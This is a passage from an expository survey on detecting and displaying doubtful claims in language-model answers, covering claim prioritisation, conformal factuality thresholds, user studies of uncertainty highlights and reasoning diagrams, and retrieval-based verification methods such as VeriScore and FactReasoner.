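The exact scores depend on the judge. Two annotators gave the same score to 58% of 73 claims and were within one point on 96%. GPT-5 matched the first annotator on 56% and was within one point on 93%. But that annotator gave 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher scores overall and matched the annotator on only 27% and 19% of claims, although they ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order. The threshold in a rule such as "flag everything scored 3 or higher" would therefore have to be reset for each judge.

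Some smoothing occurs because agents don't open most of the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the agents the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or higher fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

### Which claims to check first

A severity score doesn't show how much a claim matters to a particular reader. Someone with time for only a few checks can multiply each claim's chance of being wrong by the harm it would do:

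priority = chance of error × harm if wrong

Suppose a model's plan for a day trip to an island contains eight claims, and the traveller can check three of them. The traveller rates the harm from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last ferry back leaves at 17:40 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| The ticket office takes cards | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
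| The island's only café opens on Mondays | 0.40 | 3 | 1.20 |
| The walk to the lighthouse takes 40 minutes | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| The cliff path is open | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| The lighthouse dates from 1871 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The island has 900 residents | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| The ferry leaves from the town harbour | 0.02 | 9 | 0.18 |

The traveller should check the ferry time, the ticket office and the café. These three claims account for 60% of the total expected harm (4.70 of 7.83). Checking the three claims most likely to be wrong would cover only 30%, because two of them are trivia, and checking the three most important would cover 38%, because one is almost certainly right.

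With the best choice, the traveller can expect to find 0.9 wrong claims, compared with 1.55 from checking the most doubtful ones. A test that only counts errors found would score the second list higher, even though it leaves out the last ferry.

If the checks take different amounts of time, the traveller can divide each priority by the minutes needed. The order can also change if the scores are poorly calibrated, as scores based on agreement across samples often are. If the real chance of error for the ferry time were 0.10, its priority would fall to 1.00, equal to the walk's and below the café's. A confident error with a score near zero would stay at the bottom of the list unless the harm was very large.

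Software can only roughly estimate importance. SmoothScore's extraction prompt uses the original question to pick out a report's "load-bearing" conclusions, but everyone who asks that question gets the same list, even though a lighthouse historian and a day tripper would rate the island claims very differently.

### What a threshold leaves behind

Suppose an answer contains 25 claims, seven of them wrong, and the scorer has a sensitivity and specificity of 70% at the chosen threshold. These are the average results:

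| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Right claims | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| All claims | 10.3 | 14.7 |

The reader sees about ten flags, and about half are on true claims. Of the claims without a flag, 14% are false, compared with 28% of all claims before flagging, so it still isn't safe to leave them unchecked.

The unflagged text is also unlikely to be completely correct. If the scorer catches each wrong claim independently with a probability of 70%, it catches all seven only 8% of the time. An 80% chance of catching all seven would require a sensitivity of about 97%. If the scores of right and wrong claims form two bell curves of equal width, the same scorer would then also flag about 79% of the true claims, leaving roughly four of the 25 claims unflagged.

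### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* methods are statistical methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a known failure rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies them to the claims in a language model's answer. The user chooses a failure rate α, such as 20%, and the method deletes enough low-scoring claims that the remaining text is entirely true at least 80% of the time.

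To set the threshold, people first label the claims in n answers. For each answer i, the method finds rᵢ, the highest score of any false claim. Deleting everything at or below that score would have removed every error from that answer. The method then sorts these values and takes

τ = the k-th smallest of r₁, …, rₙ, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

(the brackets mean rounding up). In a new answer, it keeps only the claims that score above τ.

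Suppose the highest-scoring false claim in each of nine labelled answers has these scores: 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so τ is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. In the Curie answer with ten claims, this threshold keeps radium (0.95), polonium (0.90), the death in Paris (0.85) and the physics prize (0.80), and deletes three false claims and three true ones. Because the false claim about Paris remains, this answer would be one of the failures that the 20% allows for.

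The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(every kept claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

It follows from an argument about ranks. If the new answer is of the same kind as the nine labelled ones, its highest false score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth smallest of the other nine is therefore 8/10. The upper limit also requires that no scores are tied.

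The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scorer is, but with random scores the method would have to delete far more. The number of labelled answers limits how high the target can be, and a 95% target needs at least 19. With only nine, a 95% target would require the tenth smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the method would have to delete everything.

A system could flag these claims instead of deleting them, and the guarantee would then apply to the unflagged text.

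### What the guarantee assumes

The method assumes the labelled answers and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. In practice, the kind of questions, the model, the claim extractor and the labelling rules should stay the same. "True" means only that a claim would pass those labelling rules. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, counted subjective statements as acceptable.

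The promised share of fully correct answers is also an average over many questions and many possible sets of labelled answers. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half and used one half to set the threshold. The share of fully correct answers in the other half varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a developer who labels 25 answers and aims for 80% could easily end up nearer 70%.

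A single threshold can work much worse for some subjects than it does on average. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used one threshold for eight categories of question, with a target of 80% of answers being fully correct after filtering. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the remaining text was fully correct in 88% of answers about movies but only 65% of answers about artworks. The failure rate for artworks was therefore 35%, almost twice the 20% that the target allowed.

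They solve this by training a small neural network to predict from the question how strict the threshold should be. They divide each claim's uncertainty by this prediction, then apply one conformal threshold to the results. This brought movies to 80% and artworks to 81%. The overall guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, because separate labelled answers set the final threshold. However, the results varied more between random splits of the data.

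*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an earlier method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to groups of questions. In the comparison by Rubashevskii and colleagues, the method needed to know each question's category. With Gemma, it reached the target in all eight categories but deleted more claims in each than the single threshold did.

If the new answers differ from the labelled ones, the guarantee can fail. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers brought the share back to the target but left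 many more answers empty. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore label a new set of answers.

### The cost in deleted claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4 and scored claims by how often they reappeared in five new samples. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies were free of errors. Raising that share to about 80% required deleting around half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, a gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims, and for mathematics a similar gain required deleting about a tenth.

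Filtering deleted many more claims in the experiments by Rubashevskii and colleagues. At the same 80% target, the single threshold deleted 79% to 90% of all claims, depending on the model and category. It deleted 82% of Mistral 7B's true claims and left an average of 3.7 claims per answer. The adaptive method deleted about as many. Weaker models and a scorer based on token probabilities probably explain much of the difference from the GPT-4 results. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, and in a check of 40 claims, most of its disagreements with people were about true claims it had marked as false. Such mistakes make the threshold stricter than it needs to be.

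Deletion can also mislead readers. GPT-4's answer about John Estes listed four people with that name, including a blues guitarist, a politician and a football player. After filtering, only the guitarist remained. Everything in the new text may be true, but a reader looking for the politician would not learn that there was more than one John Estes.

An empty answer counts as fully correct under the usual measure, so a system can meet a high target by deleting nearly everything. To catch this, Chen and colleagues also measure how many answers still contain at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. At high targets, many answers fail these tests. Using a larger scorer didn't reliably help. Small entailment models scored biographies as well as or better than general language models, with a small fraction of the computation.

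A weaker promise can require fewer deletions. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for answers about images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps:

E[false claims kept ÷ all claims kept] ≤ α

An answer that keeps 20 claims, one of them false, fails Mohri and Hashimoto's test, even though only 5% of its claims are false. Limiting the share of false claims suits a reader who can tolerate the odd mistake in a long text, but the stricter test is better if any single error could do serious harm. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring a chosen fraction of the kept claims to be true, and found only small gains.

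### Steps that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time works badly on reasoning. Suppose the four egg steps score 0.98, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter deletes 3 × 12 = 38 and keeps 38 − 10 = 28, so the reader can't tell where the 38 came from and still has a wrong number.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each step it keeps to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the kept steps before it. GPT-4o maps which steps depend on which. At each possible risk threshold, the method deletes the steps that are too risky and every step that depends on a deleted one. It then uses labelled solutions to choose a threshold at which the remaining steps form a sound argument with the target probability.

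In the egg sum, deleting step 2 would also remove steps 3 and 4. Only "There are 3 trays with 12 eggs each" would remain, which is correct but doesn't answer the question.

The map can also improve the scores. One version averages a step's risk with the median risk of all the steps that depend on it, so the step becomes more suspect if those steps look doubtful.

On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the steps, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Filtering the steps independently missed the target under this stricter definition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered solutions back to the model to complete. With a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the filtered steps formed a sound argument, but only to 26% when the filter had treated the steps independently.

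Even so, at the 90% target only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer. The guarantee doesn't cover relevance either, so true but pointless steps would satisfy it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues considered this acceptable because the models they tested consistently tried to answer the question.

The method also needs a reliable map of the dependencies, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that one may not be available in practice. GPT-4o struggled to produce one for long solutions. The maps for biographies made no sense and even contained loops, since the facts of a life don't follow from one another as the steps of a proof do.

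*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids gaps by choosing among whole answers. It favours answers whose claims have high combined scores and uses labelled data to set the minimum score. The results were more useful than filtered answers, especially when the claims depended heavily on one another. But calibration becomes difficult if the model rarely or never writes an answer that scores high enough.

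## Showing flagged segments to readers

A flag is useful only if the reader notices it, understands what is in doubt, checks that part of the answer and judges it correctly. Researchers have tested several ways of displaying flags. Readers generally like flags, but flags don't reliably help them catch errors, and some make them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

### Ways to show doubt

The table shows how different displays could present the sentence about Curie's two Nobel Prizes. The diagram uses the egg sum in which step 2 is wrong.

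| Display | Example | What it asks of the reader |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the answer | A bar filled to 40% | Find the doubtful part without help |
| Coloured words | Dark red behind "husband" and "1915" | Work out which claims the red words belong to |
| Coloured phrases | A colour for every phrase, from well supported to doubtful | Compare the colours and decide what to check |
| Scored claims | Five short claims, each with a percentage | Decide how low is too low, and find the claim in the text |
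| Diagram of steps | Four circles, with red lines from step 2 to steps 3 and 4 | Follow the red lines back to their source |
| Ranked list | "Chemistry prize in 1915" at the top, with a reason for doubt | Decide how far down the list to go |
| Removal | The sentence stops after "1903" | Nothing, but the reader can't judge what is missing |

Coloured words need the least preparation, because they can come straight from the model's token probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each word and converted the average into an uncertainty score:

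uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

A word with an average log probability of −1.05 gets a score of 0.65. Words with higher scores have a darker red background. Readers could point at a word to see its exact score, or raise a threshold to hide the paler marks.

### What readers like and trust

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, compared several designs in two experiments with 208 people. Participants liked answers best when a colour showed the factuality score of every phrase. They found these answers easier to check than plain ones and trusted the model more. These results are all ratings, so they don't show whether participants caught more errors.

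More trust is good only if the answer deserves it. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports that the effect of factuality marks depended on whether readers had already noticed errors in the plain answer. Readers who had noticed them trusted the model more after seeing the marks, while readers who had missed them trusted it less. This makes sense, because the marks showed the first group that the system could detect the errors and alerted the second group to them. Marks linking the answer to its sources raised trust, even though readers rated the marked answers as harder to check than plain ones.

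Another option is to hide doubtful content. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested four displays with 148 people: highlighting the less factual content, highlighting the more factual content, removing the less factual content, and making the less factual content vaguer. Removing content or making it vaguer led to higher trust than highlighting, and readers thought the answers were just as good. However, readers can't check a deleted claim or even know it was there, as with the filtered answer about John Estes.

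Developers may also have a commercial reason not to mark errors. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ran experiments with 300 people in total, and 61% preferred answers with unmarked false statements to answers with marked ones. 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an admission that the model didn't know. This seems to conflict with the preference for coloured phrases, but colouring every phrase also shows readers which parts are probably right, whereas marking only the false statements draws attention to the answer's errors.

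### Eight medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues measured how people used the marks and what they thought of them. They divided 192 people into four groups of 48 and gave everyone the same eight yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had written an answer to each question in advance, and four of its answers were wrong. The participants lived in the United States, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Before answering, they could open the links in the AI's answer or search Google.

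Every group read the same answers, but the display of uncertainty differed. The first group saw no scores, the second saw a single bar for the whole answer, and the third saw coloured words. The fourth saw a diagram with the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in others, each with its own uncertainty score.

| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
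|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Coloured words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| One bar | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Coloured words raised people's overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% (odds ratio 1.62, where 1 would mean no difference). Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the colouring didn't help people tell them apart. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

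One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, so a reader sees only a few red words. The plain text around them may be reassuring. Participants disagreed more about the coloured words than about the other displays. Some said the marks guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise".

The argument diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. The estimates fell from 0.56 to 0.32 for clicking links (odds ratio 0.42) and from 0.34 to 0.25 for searching the web (odds ratio 0.81). More people in this group also said they had based their answers on the AI (74%, compared with 68%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

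The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues describe the click figures as the probability that someone clicked at all, but one confidence interval in their detailed results goes above 100%, so some of the figures may be average numbers of clicks. The two search estimates would also imply an odds ratio of about 0.63, not 0.81.

People who saw the diagram checked wrong answers more often than right ones. The estimates for searching the web were 0.34 for wrong answers and 0.16 for right ones, and people also clicked more links when the AI was wrong. The groups that saw coloured words or no scores showed no significant difference of this kind. So the diagram may have helped people choose which answers to check while reducing the total number of checks, but they still didn't give more correct answers.

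It also made people less confident in their own answers. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.96 with the diagram and 4.09 with the single bar, compared with 4.25 without scores. The differences were small to moderate (0.40 and 0.23 standard deviations). Confidence in the AI's answers was about the same in all four groups.

### Why the cause is unclear

The experiment can't show that the size of the marked unit caused any of these differences, because each group's scores came from a different method. The coloured words used token probabilities, the single bar used the model's stated confidence in its whole answer, and the diagram used its stated confidence in each argument, with a further adjustment. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, which could have affected readers even without any scores.

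Villavicencio and colleagues chose this design because developers normally use different methods for different units. They compared the scores across the displays and discussed any obvious conflicts, but they didn't correct the model's overconfidence. Readers could have behaved differently with better scores. A cleaner experiment would score every word with one method, then average those scores over each argument and over the whole answer.

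The effect on agreement also needs a second test. The experiment recorded about ten measures for each question and compared three displays with the plain answer, about 30 comparisons in all. One or two of these would probably look significant by chance, and the agreement result was close to the usual cut-off. The reduction in link clicking was larger, and participants' accounts support it. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they hadn't checked the answers, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw coloured words.

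The questions were also too hard for many participants, even after they had looked things up. One person reported searching carefully and being highly confident but got only half the answers right. Readers who check a flagged segment still need to understand what they find.

### Highlights that make readers faster

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested highlights that show which facts the reasoning uses, rather than which parts are doubtful. In highlighted chain-of-thought prompting, the model marks the key facts in a question and uses matching colours wherever its reasoning relies on them. In the egg sum, "3 trays" and "12 eggs" would each have their own colour in both the question and the steps, so a reader could quickly see where the numbers came from.

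The experiment used 120 responses to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. The 63 participants, all students, each judged ten responses and had up to two minutes for each. Some saw every response with highlights, and the others saw the same responses without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
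| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights cut the time people took by a quarter but made them much worse at catching wrong answers. Results varied widely between participants. If the two groups were about equal in size, the drop in catching wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement on right answers could easily be chance.

Whether highlights improve overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then at the rates in the table, highlights would reduce the number of right answers people reject from 191 to 140 but increase the number of wrong answers they accept from 28 to 45. Total mistakes would fall from 219 to 185. If the model's accuracy were below about 75%, highlights would increase total mistakes.

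Nguyen and colleagues also expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Relying on this may be acceptable for homework, but not where a wrong answer does much more harm than an unnecessary check. The highlights show that a step uses a number from the question, and a reader in a hurry could conclude that the step uses it correctly.

Even plain reasoning may not help readers judge an answer. In a small experiment in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each student made eight judgments in each condition, so the difference is only about four judgments out of 152. The experiment shows no clear harm from the reasoning, but it suggests that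 the reasoning gave these students little help.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations, using language models as the judges. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact check or disagreements with other solutions to the same problem, helped the judges catch errors, but changing the style or adding expressions of confidence didn't. The same may apply to flags, since a note such as "The source gives 1911" is more informative than a darker shade of red.

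### Where readers locate doubt

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first studied which parts of an answer people doubt when nothing is flagged. Twelve regular users of language models read long answers about people, events and scientific topics, highlighted anything that seemed uncertain, and explained why.

Participants' highlights ranged from a date or a technical term to a sentence or a whole passage. Participants also doubted the connection between two pieces of information. One read that astronomers had observed an object in 1054 and wondered why another sentence gave 1968 as the date of its first detection. Colouring either date wouldn't have expressed that doubt. Some hesitated over how much text to highlight, and sometimes they weren't sure whether they were uncertain at all.

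Exact names, dates and numbers often made readers suspicious, as did vague explanations and sentences packed with details. People who knew something about the topic noticed conflicts with what they knew, while those who knew little tended to doubt the whole passage. Readers preferred to search the web for specific facts and to ask the model about vague or unfamiliar terms. They ignored some doubts that were unimportant or would take too long to settle. They wanted a system to show the most doubtful parts first and give details only on request.

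U-Lens follows these preferences. It highlights words, sentences, passages and conflicts between statements, and lists them by rank beside the answer. For most units, a small scorer sets the rank by using signals from the model's generation process to estimate the chance that a claim lacks support. A language model labelled 7,059 units from 150 answers with the help of web searches. Mei and colleagues used 120 of those answers to choose and train the scorer and the other 30 to test it. For conflicts, the rank reflects how confident another model is that the statements don't fit together.

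Clicking an item opens a card with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it. Readers can change the threshold for the list and choose how much explanation they want. Items are ranked by how doubtful they are, not by the harm an error would do to a particular reader, so a trivial detail can still rank above an important one, such as the time of the last ferry.

### Five checks to spend

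Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each person prepared two AI-written texts for a teammate, one using U-Lens and the other using a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The texts covered different topics of the same type, and both displays used the same scorer. Participants could check only five things in each text, by opening a Wikipedia page or asking a language model, among other options.

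| Average result | U-Lens | Sentence labels | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes | yes |
| Time to complete a check | 2.65 minutes | 3.52 minutes | yes |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 | yes |
| Correct verdicts | 72.5% | 62.5% | no |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 | yes |
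| Mental demand, out of 7 | 3.94 | 5.56 | yes |

U-Lens most clearly helped people choose what to check. They wasted two of 80 checks with U-Lens and 28 of 80 with sentence labels. These counts assume 16 participants rather than 18, because the averages for wasted checks and correct verdicts fit 16. The analysis probably left two people out.

Yet they reached the right verdict in only 58 of the 80 checks with U-Lens. Since 78 of those checks were on real errors, people must have misjudged at least 20 errors they had chosen to check. As with the medical questions, finding the right place to check did not ensure a correct verdict.

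A trial this small can detect a large change, especially since each person used both displays, but it can't settle whether U-Lens improves verdicts. If each person's two scores were unrelated, the results would be compatible with any effect from about 8 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The participants were also young, used language models regularly, and worked with each display only once. A longer trial could show whether the benefit lasts and whether people begin to rely too heavily on the list.

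The trial also can't show which part of U-Lens made the difference, because U-Lens differed from the sentence labels in several ways. It had smaller units, a ranked list, explanations and suggestions for checking. In interviews, 16 of the 18 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first, and 17 said the cards helped them identify what was in doubt. Eight complained that there was too much explanation or that it was repetitive. Participants followed the main suggestion for how to check an item in 43 of 90 cases, so they didn't simply obey the system.

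Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. One gave a person's birthplace as an example. This is an advantage over unaided reading, because many false details look ordinary.

### Diagrams of reasoning steps

A long reasoning trace is harder to mark clearly than a short answer, because an error may affect much later steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen and colleagues built a system called ReasonDiag that shows these connections in two diagrams beside the text.

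The first diagram places the steps along a horizontal line, with wrong steps in red. Red arcs run from an error to the later steps that depend on it, and grey arcs run from expressions of doubt back to the steps they refer to. The second diagram groups the steps into sections with short summaries. A step that looks correct but relies on a wrong one is green with a red outline, so readers can tell inherited mistakes from new ones. Clicking a wrong step shows the evidence against it or the earlier steps that fail to support it.

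One mathematics student used ReasonDiag on an arithmetic trace with 97 steps. She clicked on the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but hadn't reduced the thousands digit.

Another participant, looking at a trace about baseball, noticed that the model collected facts about a player named Roy White and then stopped without comparing him with the others. The diagram made this visible because that part had no connection to the final answer, whereas coloured text would probably have hidden it.

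The red marks were often wrong. ReasonDiag flags clear errors, but also facts for which a web search finds conflicting sources or none, and steps that rely on even a minor unstated assumption. On the 13 traces that Chen and colleagues labelled by hand, it found an average of 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct.

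Chen and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace. This tradeoff makes sense only if users can dismiss false alarms quickly. About 44% of the false alarms occurred because a mistake in judging an early step had spread to later ones, so a user could dismiss several by checking the first. But in the longest trace, which had 154 checkable sentences, only about one flag in twenty was correct.

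Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. They had no other display to compare it with, and the study reported their ratings and comments, not how many errors they found. The lowest rating for the design, 5.44, was for how clearly it showed errors spreading. Several people disliked the clutter, and one said that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Others wanted the tool to correct errors as well as mark them.

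Such diagrams also require access to the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of it, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full trace. ReasonDiag can check a detailed summary, but the summary may leave out the faulty step.

### Text without a mark

The main danger of flags is that readers assume the unmarked text is safe. One U-Lens participant said there was "no way" they would check an error in an unmarked sentence, and another admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for issues that U-Lens might have missed, which could cancel out the time saved.

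A claim may be unmarked because the system found evidence for it, because the scorer detected no uncertainty, or because the system never scored it. Most displays make these cases look the same. Confident errors are a particular problem because the scorer detects no uncertainty in them, so a false claim looks as safe as a true one.

Flags can still help overall. In an invented example, an answer contains seven false claims and a scorer flags 70% of them, or about five. Without flags, a reader would notice 30% of the errors, or 2.1 on average. With flags, the reader catches 70% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, because the unmarked text gets less attention. The average rises to 3.6. But if the scorer flagged fewer than a third of the errors, the same reader would find more errors without flags.

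Colouring every phrase leaves no text unmarked and shows that even the safest parts have only a score. However, readers could think the colour for a high score means someone has checked the claim. Separate labels for "a source confirms this", "no doubt found" and "not checked" would be clearer, though readers would have more to read.

Mei and colleagues recommend telling readers what the system has and hasn't checked, and letting them switch between the flagged items and a full review. A developer could also add one or two randomly chosen unflagged claims to the list of things to check. This would remind readers that the list is incomplete and, over many answers, show how often unflagged claims are wrong.

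Mei and colleagues counted how many checks were of real errors, but they didn't report how many errors people missed in the unmarked text. A direct test would insert known errors into unmarked text and compare how many of them people find with and without flags elsewhere in the answer. It should also include real errors that the scorer misses, since inserted ones may be easier to notice.

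## Retrieving evidence for the segments in doubt

A program can check a flagged claim by searching for passages about it, having a language model judge whether the passages support it, and updating the claim's score. Searching takes time and money, so many systems search only for the most doubtful claims or steps.

### One claim from query to verdict

The simplest query for checking the false claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1915", which scored 0.40, is the claim itself. But this could bring up pages about Richard Willstätter, who won the prize that year, so a question without the doubtful date ("When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?") may work better. The search might return one passage that dates her chemistry prize to 1911 and another that says only that she won two Nobel Prizes.

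A language model then compares the claim with the passages. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, define three verdicts:

- The claim is supported if the passages back every part of it and none contradicts any part.
- It is contradicted if a passage conflicts with some part of it and no other passage backs that part.
- It is undecided if the passages don't settle some part of it, or disagree about it.

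The passages back the prize but conflict with the date, so the verdict is "contradicted".

*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) updates a claim's score using evidence from scientific simulators, such as climate models. If the evidence agrees with the claim, its score becomes 1. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the system corrects it and gives the new version a score of 1. Otherwise the claim keeps its old score. The same rule would also work with evidence from documents.

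This rule treats the evidence and the judge as infallible. Bayes' theorem allows for mistakes:

new score = s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the old score, and t and f are the shares of true and false claims that receive the verdict in question. With invented rates for the judge, the Curie claim's score of 0.40 would change as follows.

| Verdict | Share of true claims that get it | Share of false claims that get it | New score |
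|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Undecided | 25% | 45% | 0.27 |
| Contradicted | 5% | 45% | 0.07 |

An undecided verdict lowers the score a little here, because this judge is undecided on false claims more often than on true ones. The calculation is reliable only if the old score was well calibrated.

### From FActScore to VeriFastScore

Later methods follow the pattern of FActScore (2023), which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and uses a language model to decide whether they support it. SAFE (2024) uses Google Search instead, so it covers more subjects. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, checks that it is relevant, and runs up to five searches before giving a verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one claim can take 13 calls to a language model or search engine.

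VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that a search could check. It runs one Google search per claim and keeps up to ten results. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates that scoring a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims still takes about 60 calls and about 100 seconds.

Their own method searches for evidence on each sentence before extracting any claims, then puts all the results in one prompt. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, takes the answer and about 4,000 tokens of evidence, and lists and labels every claim in a single call. The team trained the model on VeriScore's output for about 9,000 answers.

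This reduced the average search time from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds and the average model time from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speedup of 6.6 times. The average times above give a speedup of about 4.5 times, so the 6.6 may be an average of the speedups for individual answers.

VeriFastScore's accuracy figures measure how often it agrees with VeriScore, not how often its labels are correct. It gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different label to 18%, and it missed 15%. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for models' average scores. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a particular claim needs correcting.

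### A graph of claims and passages

A passage found for one claim is often relevant to another. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) therefore builds a graph that links claims to passages and calculates a probability for each claim. Every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and every passage from a trusted source starts at 0.99. A language model decides whether each passage entails or contradicts each claim, and how probable that relation is.

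In their example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The method calculates a weight for each possibility:

claim true: 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.043

claim false: 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.093

The terms with 0.01 account for the chance that a passage is wrong. The claim's probability is 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.093), or 0.32. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59.

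Suppose an answer falsely claims that Curie won her chemistry prize in 1915 and that she shared it with her husband. A search for the first claim finds a passage about her winning the 1911 prize alone. A search for the second finds only pages about the couple's physics prize. If each claim is checked only against its own search results, the second stays at 0.5. If the graph links the passage about the 1911 prize to both claims, and the passage contradicts each with probability 0.9, both drop to about 0.11.

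Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had labelled every claim. All the methods in the table used Llama 3.1 70B and the same Wikipedia passages. The last column gives the average gap between the estimated and true shares of supported claims.

| Method | F1 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FActScore | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 |
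| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, with links between passages too | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Sharing the passages produced the whole improvement. Links between passages added nothing, mostly because the linked passages contained the same information. Sharing also requires a good judge of entailment. When a small classifier judged entailment, sharing lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53 and tripled the number of claims marked as contradicted.

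The graph also takes a lot of computation. An average biography had 31 claims, and the method retrieved up to three passages for each. With 93 different passages, comparing each with every claim would take 2,883 prompts, and comparing the passages with one another would raise the total to about 11,500. FActScore would need 31 prompts to judge the same claims.

### Letting a low score trigger the search

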